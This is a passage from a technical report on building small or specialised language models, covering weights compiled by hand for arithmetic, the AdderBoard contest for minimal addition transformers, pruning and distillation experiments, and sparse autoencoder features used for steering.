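One difficulty is that current language models rescale their activations at every layer by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold, so a stored 7 may reach the next layer as 0.14. Sah's method stores a reference value of 1 next to the 7. The same rescaling turns the 1 into 0.02, so the ratio is still 7. The feed-forward blocks compute this ratio by adding up the outputs of many neurons whose sensitivities are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

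Finding room for the circuit is harder. Sah proves that if a model's activations use all of its dimensions to some extent, clearing a few for new variables always loses some information. His method therefore widens the model. In IBM's Granite 4.2, a three-billion-parameter model, the arithmetic circuit adds 1,140 dimensions to the existing 2,560. Control versions that put the circuit within the original width, or omitted one of the method's components, failed at either arithmetic or ordinary language tests.

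The compiled circuits answered 99.17% of 1,200 arithmetic problems correctly in Granite and all of them in Qwen 3.5 4B. With light fine-tuning on 12,800 examples instead, the models reached only 42% and 62%. The circuits never switched on by mistake in 11,134 tests on unrelated text. These results come from a preprint by a single independent researcher, but they are encouraging evidence that parts can combine predictably, as this approach requires.

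Compiled weights help much less with making models small. The Granite circuit has at most 1.33 million non-zero weights, but the widened model has 7.23 billion parameters when stored in ordinary full weight tables, more than twice as many as before. Sah avoids most of this increase by storing the circuit separately in sparse form. A language model can also send its arithmetic to a Python interpreter, which gives exact answers without adding any weights, so compiling makes sense mainly where the model has to work without outside tools.

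Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM2*, insert a whole story generator into Qwen3.5-0.8B. They build on QwenPU, which put a simulated processor into a language model's weights and ran a small story-writing model on it as a program. That took about 25,000 steps of the host model per character. *LM2* compiles the story generator's calculations directly into 40 added layers and needs one step per character.

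To make this possible, they trained the generator so that every calculation would stay exact in the host's number format, which represents whole numbers reliably only up to 256. Each hidden neuron outputs 1 if its total input z reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers, two ReLU units are enough:

ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)

With a threshold of 3, an input of 5 gives 3 − 2 = 1, and an input of 2 gives 0 − 0 = 0.

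In the tested runs, the combined model produced the same characters as the generator alone. However, it takes up 18.1 gigabytes, whereas the original 0.8 billion weights need about 1.6 at two bytes each. The generator also predicts text poorly for its size. It has 5.7 million non-zero weights and scores 1.145 bits per character on unseen stories, where lower is better, while the model that QwenPU ran scores 0.894 with 260,000 parameters. The two differ in more than their arithmetic, but restricting a network to calculations that compile cleanly probably makes it considerably worse at predicting text. Chawla and Dhiman had to start from a trained generator because they had no story-writing program to compile.

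### The smallest network that can add

Addition has a known algorithm, and a contest called AdderBoard has measured how few parameters a transformer needs to perform it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who maintains the contest, began by asking two coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Other people then joined in, many working with AI agents.

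Each entry must contain at least one attention layer and produce the sum one digit at a time. The surrounding code may not do any of the addition, and it must be able to run a different task when given other weights. The test consists of 10,000 random pairs of numbers and ten edge cases, such as long chains of carries. Entries with trained weights and entries with hand-set weights have separate rankings.

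By April 2026, the smallest trained entry on the leaderboard had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded one had 10, both with perfect scores. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) claims a trained model with 57 parameters, which was not yet on the leaderboard in April.

| Weights | Parameters | Accuracy | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 6,080 | 100% | Claude Code's first model |
| Trained | 1,644 | 99.04% | Codex's first model |
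| Trained | 311 | 99.999% | Early entry with compressed weight tables |
| Trained | 62 | 100% | Smallest on the April 2026 leaderboard |
| Trained | 57 | 100% | Zarechnev's claim |
| Hand-coded | 36 | 100% | Former leader, explained below |
| Hand-coded | 10 | 100% | Smallest on the April 2026 leaderboard |

### Adding 27 and 35

The 36-parameter entry is easier to follow than the smallest one, and its designer explains it in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*. The network keeps the whole sum in a single activation. In a two-digit version, the input might be "27+35=" and the correct output would be "062", because the answer always has one more digit than the numbers being added.

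The network first computes each digit's place value. It uses ALiBi, a standard method of weakening attention with distance, set so that each additional step divides the attention weight by ten. One attention head attends to the most recent marker, which is the start of the text, the plus sign or the equals sign. The 2 and the 3 are both one step after a marker, so they get the same place value, and the 7 and the 5 get a tenth of it. This lines up the digits of the two numbers. Multiplying by a constant then turns the place values into 10 and 1.

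| Token | 2 | 7 | + | 3 | 5 | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place value | 10 | 1 | | 10 | 1 | |
| Contribution | 20 | 7 | | 30 | 5 | |

The contributions total 62. A second layer combines them, but because attention weights always add up to 1, it can only calculate their average, which is 62 divided by the number of positions. The network divides the numbers it compares with the total by the same amount, so the results of the comparisons don't change.

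To write the answer, the network picks the digit d for which (d + ½) × place value is closest to what remains of the total. In the hundreds place, the candidates are 50 for a 0, 150 for a 1 and so on. The total is 62, which is closest to 50, so the network writes 0. In the tens place, 6 stands for 65, which is closer to 62 than 55 or 75, so it writes 6. Digits after the equals sign count as negative, so writing the 6 leaves 62 − 60 = 2. In the ones place, 1 stands for 1.5 and 2 stands for 2.5, which are equally close to 2, so the design has to break the tie upward to get the correct digit, 2.

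The ones digits contribute 12 to the total. The extra ten is already part of the 62 when the network selects the tens digit, so there is no separate step for carrying.

Doing the whole calculation in one number requires high precision. The sum of two ten-digit numbers can have 11 digits, but an ordinary 32-bit number holds only about seven digits. The designer and the maker of the 33-parameter entry both used 64-bit numbers. Language models commonly use 16 bits, so this adder would fail at their usual precision.

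In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu designed a network that handles carries more explicitly. It replaces attention with convolution, which combines neighbouring positions using fixed weights. For each place, the network adds the two digits, a tenth of the sum of the pair to the right, and a hundredth of the sum of the pair after that. For 27 + 35, the tens place gives 5 + 1.2 = 6.2. Dropping the fraction leaves the digit 6, with the carry included. A few ReLU neurons round down and remove any ten that belongs to the next place.

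This design would need only about ten parameters, but it would make mistakes when a carry must pass through too many digits. In 9999 + 0001, the thousands place gives 9 + 0.9 + 0.09 = 9.99, so the network would write 9 instead of 0. Liu expected it to be right 99.5% of the time, enough to meet the contest's threshold. The example supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about edge cases.

### What the parameter counts compare

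What counts as a parameter heavily affects the leaderboard's apparent finding that training needs six times as many parameters as the task requires. AdderBoard counts a number once even if the network uses it in several places, and it does not count fixed position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position.

The code for the hand-coded adder, *TinyAdder*, has several versions. One has 95 parameters, counting every non-zero weight. Another has 36, counting each repeated value once and leaving out weights that merely copy a number. A third has nine because it generates many of its weights from a few shared values, which its author admits is "pushing the rules".

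Zarechnev's 57-parameter model uses one table of ten numbers for three jobs. Sharing the table saves memory, but the network still does as much arithmetic as it would with three separate tables. The model also contains ten frozen values, eight of them zeros, that are not included in the 57. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets stricter rules for a rival contest, counting frozen parameters and most stored constants, so the model could have as many as 67 parameters under those rules.

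Zarechnev estimated that trained networks need only 1.43 times as many parameters as hand-coded ones, because the best hand-coded adders he compared with had 36 to 40. Comparing the same trained model with the ten-parameter hand-coded entry gives a much larger ratio. The ratio could change again if people find smaller networks of either kind, so it is not a fixed property of training.

Human design also accounts for much of the trained entries' small size. Zarechnev started from another person's 242-parameter model and reduced it in twelve steps, adding a constraint and retraining at each step. The digits of both inputs and the answer share the same ten position codes, so most of the digit alignment is built into the architecture. The model also reads and writes numbers starting from the ones digit, the order in which carries propagate.

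Long chains of carries are very rare in random sums, so Zarechnev also adjusted the training data, using mostly hard cases at first and gradually reducing their share. All three training runs with 74 parameters then succeeded, whereas only about one in ten runs with 75 parameters had succeeded under the earlier schedule. Papailiopoulos notes that several participants had seen accuracy change sharply at around 800 parameters. Since later models less than a tenth that size learned the task perfectly, this threshold must have come from the designs and training methods of the time.

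Zarechnev found some of his parameter reductions by inspecting the trained network, as those hoping for smaller models would expect. One row of a weight table had shrunk almost to zero, so he removed it and saved three parameters. The network had placed its digits on a nearly perfect circle, so he replaced two radii with one. But inspection could also mislead. Two tables looked so different that replacing them with a single shared table seemed bound to fail, yet when he did so, training produced a different solution that worked just as well. A trained network's weights show one way of doing the task, and inspecting them can miss smaller solutions.

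Hand-coded solutions may be hard to find by training. Liu's design needs weights in the ratio 1 to 10 to 100, which is hard to learn, and a ReLU neuron that starts out inactive on every input may stay inactive. His trained network needed 181 parameters, though its weights came close to that ratio. The 36-parameter adder's designer doubts that a transformer could learn his solution, because its extremely large scores would probably make training unstable.

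Trained networks often do addition in ways that a programmer would not choose. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer divided the task into parallel streams for the individual digits, used different algorithms for different positions, and did badly on a rare kind of sum. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator inside a neural network* describes an addition module in the general language model Llama 3.1 8B. The module represents numbers as positions on circles, and the model uses it for dates as well as sums. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts that to February.

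A hand-coded adder with ten parameters would be no substitute for this module, because it would take in and put out digits, while the rest of Llama produces and uses circular representations. A developer would have to convert between the two for every task that uses addition, and these conversions could easily need more parameters than the adder.

### Where nobody knows the algorithm

The 36-parameter adder's designer says he can hand-code addition but not poetry writing. People can write poems without being able to state a procedure that produces good ones. The same is true of most of what language models do, such as judging whether a sentence sounds natural or working out what "it" refers to.

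For the coding assistant, a programmer could specify how to match brackets, close a quoted string or add two numbers, but conventional software already does these jobs exactly and with little compute. No such specification exists for choosing a helpful variable name or guessing what a user wants from a vague request. A developer who compiled every task that has a known algorithm would still have to train a model for the rest, which needs most of the parameters.

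AI agents may extend the range of skills that people can write by hand. They helped with many of the hand-coded adders, and an agent wrote the modules in the weight-writing experiment described in the first section. This reduces the effort, but the agent still needs a procedure to express in weights.

The alternative is to recover the procedure from a network that has learned the task, as Cammarata and colleagues did with curves. They had an unusual advantage because the ten detectors are rotated copies of one pattern, so understanding one helps greatly in understanding the rest. Language has no obvious symmetry of this kind. *The New Compiler Stack* also describes a way to train a modified transformer so that software can later convert it into a readable Python program. This removes the need to know the algorithm in advance, but it works only for networks trained under the method's restrictions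 from the start.

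## Making a narrow model by training, distillation or pruning

Nobody can write out most of what a coding assistant does, so its developer has to get those abilities from training. The developer could train a small network on code alone, train it to imitate a large model, or start with the large model and remove whatever doesn't serve code. Michaud and colleagues compared these methods, first on invented tasks where they knew which skills a network had to learn, and later on a language model.

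### When narrow data is not enough

Training on code alone seems simplest, because the model never sees Roman history. To study when this fails, Michaud and colleagues invented a task called compositional multitask sparse parity. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group has an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Each input begins with control bits, and each control bit has its own set of task bits later in the input. The correct answer is the parity of all the task bits whose control bits are on.

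A tiny version might have two control bits and four task bits. The first control bit goes with the first two task bits, and the second with the last two. If the task bits are 1011, the answers are as follows:

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The last row is a composite task. A network that can already answer the two simpler questions only has to take the parity of their answers, 1 and 0, to answer the third.

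The actual experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits, with four task bits for each control bit, so the composite task was the parity of 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple subtasks and the composite task. Within two billion samples, 27 of them learned the composite task, most in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained on the composite task alone, and none learned it within the same limit, even though they saw far more examples of it. Only a fifth of the mixed data was composite.

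Parity is hard to learn because any missing bit can flip the answer, so a network that tracks 15 of the 16 relevant bits is still right only half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. The simple subtasks let training find the four sets of four bits separately. This fits Olah's speculation that complex circuits may need simpler ones as stepping stones.

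Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four simple parities and the second combines them. As evidence, they report that networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite task much more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer until the parameter counts matched did not help. These shallow networks still learned faster from the mixture than from composite samples alone. Since they had no second layer to combine partial answers, broad data must also help in some other way.

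They call the task "fairly contrived" and note that developers can train many specialised systems on narrow data. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to learn from a large text collection. The broad data in this experiment also consisted only of parts of the composite task. By analogy, a coding assistant may need to learn from English prose to understand comments and requests, but the experiment gives no reason to think it needs recipes. Developers who filter training data to keep out a dangerous capability are similarly unsure which other skills depend on what they remove.

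### Scoring and removing components

If a network can learn some skills only from broad data, a developer who wants a small specialist has to transfer those skills from a general model. Michaud and colleagues tried to do this by pruning whole groups of weights. For a neuron, the group consists of its incoming weights, its constant and its outgoing weights. Each group g gets an ablation score, measured on the data the narrow model should handle:

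s_g = | average loss of the full network − average loss with g set to zero |

Pruning removes the groups with the lowest scores first. Because the formula discards the sign, a neuron that makes predictions worse can score as highly as one that improves them.

Measuring the scores takes a separate test for each component, which is impractical for a network with many thousands of neurons. For large networks, Michaud and colleagues estimate all the scores from a single gradient calculation:

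ŝ_g = | Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ)(−θᵢ) |, summed over the weights θᵢ in g

The gradient ∂L/∂θᵢ is the rate at which the loss L changes with the weight θᵢ, and −θᵢ is the change needed to bring the weight to zero. For example, if the loss rises by 0.02 per unit decrease in a weight, removing a weight of 0.5 should raise the loss by about 0.01. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the weight goes to zero, which may be badly wrong for a large group of weights.

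A developer can also train the network to become easier to prune. Michaud and colleagues do this by adding a "group lasso" penalty to the loss:

λ Σ_g √(Σ θᵢ²), where the inner sum runs over the weights in g

Each group adds the length (L2 norm) of its weight vector to the penalty, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The pull towards zero doesn't weaken as a group shrinks, so groups that contribute little to the task shrink almost to nothing. The penalty also favours concentrating weight in a few groups. Before multiplying by λ, two groups of length 1 give a penalty of 2, while a single group with the same sum of squared weights gives 1.41.

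They tested these methods on small networks that had learned two families of parity tasks, each with three simple subtasks and their composite. They aimed to keep one composite task and remove the other. Plain pruning quickly reduced accuracy on the wanted task, but 1,000 steps of recovery training restored it, even in heavily pruned networks. Since 1,000 steps are too few to learn the task from scratch, pruning must have left part of the mechanism intact.

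The unwanted skill often survived too. Even after they had pruned as far as the wanted task allowed, a little retraining could bring back some of that skill. Some neurons had high scores for tasks in both families. The families used different task bits, so they didn't have to share neurons, but a network could use fewer neurons if the same mechanism combined partial answers in both.

The amount of entanglement depended heavily on the random starting weights. In some networks, pruning for one skill permanently removed the other. This fits Lecomte and colleagues' finding that features can come to share neurons by accident. A developer might therefore gain more from a second training run than from a better pruning method, though retraining a large language model would be very expensive.

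The group lasso worked much better here. After 10,000 steps of penalised training on the wanted task, the networks tolerated heavier pruning, and Michaud and colleagues could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. This is good evidence that a skill can be removed cleanly, at least in a network with 24 input bits and two families of skills.

### Pruning a language model for Python

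Michaud and colleagues next tested pruning on a more natural task, recognising only the even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and identified 98.7% of all digits correctly. They pruned it with the group lasso and, separately, with gradient scores followed by recovery training. For comparison, they trained small networks from scratch and distilled others from the general network.

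Every method had to reach 97% accuracy. Both kinds of pruning gave better trade-offs between network size and amount of training data than the other methods. Only pruning could consistently produce networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. The group lasso was very sensitive to its settings. Pruning quickly and repairing the damage afterwards often worked best.

For language models, the narrow task was predicting the next token (word fragment) in Python files. Michaud and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion parameters, and removed feed-forward neurons and dimensions of the residual stream. This pruning quickly raised the loss, but training on Python afterwards repaired the damage more efficiently than using the group lasso to prevent it. They also trained networks of nine sizes from scratch and distilled nine more from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The pruned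 models needed much less data than either group to reach a given loss at a given size.

Choosing components by their scores mattered little after recovery training. In one comparison, Michaud and colleagues removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions, choosing either those with the lowest scores or a random set. The model pruned by score was better at first. After 5,365 steps of recovery training, it matched the original model's loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301.

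### Are there Python neurons?

If some neurons were used only for Python, deleting half of all neurons at random should destroy about half of these, while pruning with a good score would spare nearly all of them. The randomly pruned model should then have much more to relearn. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the relevant features don't seem to sit in separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least not in a way they can detect with their score. Features spread across many neurons would explain the result, since random deletion weakens each feature only slightly.

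One reason to be cautious about this conclusion is that the gradient scores were much less accurate for residual dimensions than for neurons. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation with the measured effect of removal was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual dimensions. Using the scores to choose residual dimensions was therefore close to choosing at random, which is unsurprising because the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary.

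The score also measures a neuron's effect only on Python. A neuron that handles English grammar may help with both code comments and recipes, and it would get a high score even though it is not specific to Python. To find neurons that serve only Python, a researcher has to compare their effects on Python with their effects on other text. Michaud and colleagues did not test their pruned language models outside Python, so the two versions could have been equally good at Python but differed in how well they handled recipes.

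Finally, recovery training can hide differences between methods of choosing components. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) zeroed half the individual weights in general language models, then adjusted the remaining weights, one block at a time, to reproduce the original model's activations. In a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, removing the smallest weights left an average accuracy of 41% on ordinary language tests, compared with 59% for Wanda, which also considers the activations each weight receives. After the adjustment, both reached 61.5%. In a half-billion-parameter version, Wanda still led by about four points after the adjustment. Simple selection methods therefore become competitive in large models if the developer adjusts the remaining weights afterwards.

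Other work on random pruning is consistent with this. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Randomness in LLM Pruning*, found that removing random structures from language models was a surprisingly good baseline, particularly when they removed few. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning* reports that a network randomly pruned before training can match its dense equivalent after training. An untrained network has no skills to preserve, but the result suggests that training can adapt to many different sets of remaining connections.

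Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, give the best evidence for specialised neurons. They used versions of Qwen 2.5 that its developers had specialised in mathematics or code. They scored each feed-forward neuron by taking its average activation on target prompts, subtracting its average on question-answering and dialogue prompts, and dividing by the neuron's standard deviation. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons consistently did less damage to the target task than removing random ones.

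They also ran the test in reverse, removing the highest-scoring neurons. Performance on the target task collapsed completely after they removed about 10%, while performance on the other tasks stayed relatively stable. This is hard to explain if every neuron contributes equally to every task.

The experiment contradicts Michaud and colleagues less directly than it may seem to. It compared targeted with random pruning before recovery training, at which point Michaud and colleagues also found that targeted pruning did better. The random baseline used only two seeds, and the other tasks were scored by how similar the pruned model's answers were to the original's, which is an easier test to pass than whether code runs. Siam and colleagues also expected mathematics and code to share neurons, so they never tried to separate the two. The results most reasonably suggest that some neurons matter much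 more to code than others, but they don't yet show that code can be separated from the rest of the model.

### What a better score might change

A component's importance score depends on which output is used to compute it. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering school mathematics problems. If attention heads are kept according to their importance to the final answer, the score mostly reflects copying, because the reasoning usually already contains the answer. When Mishra scored heads on the reasoning instead, two models with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28 and 32 percentage points more of the problems after the same amount of pruning. The results for two larger models were too variable to support a conclusion.

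This effect is much larger than would be expected if all choices were as good as random, but Mishra did no recovery training. Michaud and colleagues' result raises doubt about whether the advantage would remain after such training.

Mishra also found that single neurons are too small a unit to score reliably. He split the examples used for scoring in half and ranked the neurons on each half. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.06 for single neurons but 0.78 for groups of 100. The effects of individual neurons often cancelled out. In 90% of the groups, the sum of the members' separate effects had the wrong sign, for example predicting that removing the group would help when it actually hurt. Michaud and colleagues' method could go wrong in the same way, because it scores neurons one at a time and then deletes thousands together.

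Better measurement may still fail to find parts that serve only one skill. Mishra tried to isolate neurons specific to reasoning by subtracting each neuron's importance on other text from its importance on reasoning. Removing these neurons damaged reasoning less than removing the neurons with the highest overall importance, so a developer who protected only the reasoning-specific neurons would protect the wrong set. The evidence is a single-author preprint covering one family of models, but it fits the idea that skills depend heavily on shared parts.

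Some newer pruning methods take this sharing into account. *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) scores parameters separately on general and task data, divides them into shared and exclusive groups, and combines the scores. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) masks one attention head at a time and measures the increase in loss on a particular task. This method outperformed Wanda in most tests that removed 10–20% of the weights, with relative gains of up to 61% on a set of school science questions, but pruning at these levels leaves most of the model in place.

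Researchers who search for circuits prune much more heavily, but for much narrower tasks. A standard example is completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) found very sparse circuits for this task and even sparser ones for choosing a pronoun to match a name. The larger model generally tolerated equal or heavier pruning, which suggests that its extra size added redundancy rather than making these circuits bigger.

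The choice of method matters at this scale. *APP* (2025) reports that a standard pruning method often removed heads that were essential to the task but active only on particular inputs. The circuits it left were also significantly larger than equally accurate circuits found by path patching, a slower method that tests connections one at a time. Comparing pairs of nearly identical inputs helped to keep the specialised heads. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that selecting heads by fast gradient-based scores also dropped heads that work together with others. They avoided this by using the scores only for a first selection and a more careful pruning method for the rest.

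These results make it less likely that targeted selection is useless in general. But a circuit that picks the right name in one sentence pattern does far less than a coding assistant must. Working with Python files requires a great many such behaviours, and a developer would have to keep every component that any of them depends on.

### Does pruning really beat distillation?

Michaud and colleagues conclude that if a developer already has a general model, pruning it appears more efficient than distilling a new one. The condition matters because the pruned model starts with everything Llama-3.2-1B learned in pretraining, while the distilled students start from random weights, and the comparison counts only the data used after that point. This is sensible for someone who can download the general model for free, but it doesn't show that pruning is a better way to transfer knowledge.

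Meta had also made Llama-3.2-1B by pruning and distilling a larger model, so the winning method had already benefited from distillation. A fairer test would start both models from the same inherited weights, then train one only on Python text and the other also on a teacher's probabilities. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work showing that distillation works substantially better when the student has had some pretraining. They also did not tune their training settings for each size of language model, and they call their result tentative.

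Loss on Python text may also not reflect damage that a user would notice. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that its ability to follow instructions failed first. With 30% removed, its score on a test of following explicit instructions had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, and it had largely lost the ability to produce output in a required format. Knowledge declined more slowly, and basic language modelling lasted longest. A pruned coding assistant could therefore predict Python well but fail to follow a request to return only a function.

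Training only on the target domain may not be the best way to repair a pruned model. In tests on a smaller Llama model, Salim and colleagues found that examples from the target domain, alone or mixed with general text, were best for deciding what to remove. General instructions were better for repairing the model afterwards, even when the goal was school mathematics. The differences were small, and each training run used a single seed. *PASER* (2025) found that training on a full set of instruction data could work less well than training on a subset chosen to target the abilities that pruning had damaged most.

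The comparison with an ordinary small model is especially unfavourable to light repair. Siam and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned coding models on 7,000 examples and tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which the generated code has to pass hidden tests. Their figures also include an unpruned model from the same family with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Model | Neurons removed | Problems solved after pruning | Solved after fine-tuning | Memory | Tokens per second |
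|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | None | 85.4% | | 14.3 GB | 35.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 20% | 65.9% | 78.1% | 12.2 GB | 39.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 35% | 43.3% | 68.3% | 10.6 GB | 42.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 1.5B | None | 62.8% | | 2.9 GB | 46.2 |

After losing 35% of its neurons, the large model solves only slightly more problems than the ordinary small one, but it uses more than three times the memory and runs more slowly. Removing only neurons limited the savings because it left the attention heads intact. A developer with little money for retraining would usually do better to download the small model.

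### How developers make small models

Companies that release small models can combine pruning and distillation. They prune a large model to get a good starting point, then train the result to imitate the original. NVIDIA helped establish this recipe with its Minitron models. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes a model with 8.3 billion parameters that NVIDIA cut from one with 15.6 billion and retrained on 94 billion tokens. The pruned model scored 63.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Llama 3 8B scored 65.3% after training on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 160 times as many. As in Michaud and colleagues' comparison, the 94 billion tokens exclude the parent model's own training, which took eight trillion.

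NVIDIA's guidelines recommend narrowing layers rather than removing them in models of up to 15 billion parameters. NVIDIA later made two four-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with narrower layers and the other with 16 layers instead of 32 (*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, 2024). *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that distillation on about 94 billion tokens had not restored the original's reasoning in the 16-layer version. NVIDIA had reported stronger results only after further stages, including training on mathematics and code.

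The recipe now also works on larger and more varied models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-H* (2025) reduced a model from 56 to 47 billion parameters. It briefly trained the three most promising pruned candidates, on about seven billion tokens, then trained the best one on another 63 billion. The paper found the brief training essential for picking the best candidate, which suggests that scores taken before recovery training poorly predict the final result.

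*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, then pruned it to nine billion parameters so that it could process 128,000 tokens of context on a single graphics card with 22 GiB of memory. The pruned model generates long outputs three to six times faster than Qwen3-8B at comparable or better accuracy. Much of that speed probably comes from its design, which combines attention layers with another kind called Mamba, rather than from pruning.

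The most detailed account of the method in 2026 is *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), from the French company Mistral. Mistral pruned a parent model with 24 billion parameters to 14 billion and trained the result to imitate the parent. It then pruned that model to eight billion, trained it in the same way, and repeated the process to reach three billion. Training used one to three trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for the rival Qwen 3 models.

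Mistral uses a simple method to decide what to keep, which doesn't require knowing what any component represents. It keeps the layers whose outputs are largest relative to their inputs, and the feed-forward neurons with the largest average activations. In the residual stream, it keeps the directions along which activations vary most, instead of deleting existing dimensions. This avoids relying on arbitrary axes, which probably weakened Michaud and colleagues' scores.

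| Test | Parent, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general facts) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |

The smallest model keeps 88% of its parent's score on Python programs but only 75% on general facts. This fits the guess that facts are easier to remove than the mechanisms that many tasks share. But all three small models score higher than their parent on mathematics, so their scores also reflect what they learned after pruning.

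The choice of teacher partly explains this. When Mistral's researchers used a version of the parent already trained to follow instructions as the teacher, the student became much better at mathematics and code, but its factual knowledge barely changed. During the main training phase, students learned more from the 24-billion-parameter parent than from Mistral Medium 3, a larger and more capable model, but Mistral Medium 3 was the better teacher in the later training on instructions.

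*Minitron-SSM* (2025) describes how NVIDIA compressed an eight-billion-parameter model to four billion, then distilled it on mathematics and code data in one round and on instruction-following and general conversation data in the next. Developers can thus shape a small model's strengths considerably by choosing its data and teacher, without finding the circuits responsible.

A method based on features would have to improve on this at equal size and equal total training compute. One direct test would replace Mistral's choice of components with one based on features and leave the rest of the recipe unchanged. In Michaud and colleagues' experiment, random pruning caught up with targeted pruning after a few thousand steps, so any advantage might well disappear over a trillion tokens. Features could help more with removing knowledge, which Mistral did not attempt. Its three-billion-parameter model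 still answers 59% of general trivia questions correctly.

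## Features found inside trained models and their use for steering

Michaud and colleagues' pruning experiments suggested that features aren't stored in separate neurons. A developer who wants to choose which features to keep therefore has to find the directions that represent them, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose x is the list of activations at one point in a language model while it reads one word fragment. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the equations for Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models:

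z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature. The function σ sets it to zero unless it reaches a threshold learned for that feature. Each row of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, so the rebuilt list x̂ is a constant plus a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. These rows are the dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

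where ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error, ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each one.

The penalty affects what the dictionary leaves out. If a direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the rest of the reconstruction, including it with strength a lowers the squared error by a². This reduces the total loss only if a² is greater than λ. With λ = 0.25, any contribution weaker than 0.5 stays out, even if the model depends on it. The dictionary also tends to leave out rare features, because it has a fixed number of rows and a row for something that appears once in a million texts hardly changes the average error. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise expect the loss to favour common topics. A dictionary is therefore more likely to have an entry for Python strings than for an obscure Python library.

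### How a direction gets a name

Training produces features without labels, so researchers usually collect the texts on which each feature is strongest and ask a language model what those texts have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists such labels for Gemma Scope. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that these labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

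A label based on when a feature is active can also misdescribe what the feature does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature in Gemma 2 that is active on the word "primary". Strengthening it a little had no effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Strengthening a feature in a later layer had a clear effect on the output, making the model continue a story about a girl by describing her hair.

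Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which affect the text it writes. To find output features, they strengthen each feature once on the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely its associated words become. In the Gemma models they tested, input features were mostly in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. Few features scored highly as both. A developer who chose "Python features" by what activates them would therefore collect many that detect Python but few that help the model write it.

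Jørgensen and Hansen label features using the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They measure how well each feature's activity predicts each tag and keep the 50 best matches in each forum. They then strengthen the feature to see whether the model starts to write about the topic, which is the kind of causal test needed to identify a part of a model. For most of the labels, strengthening the feature worked about as well as asking the model directly for the topic.

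### How complete the dictionary is

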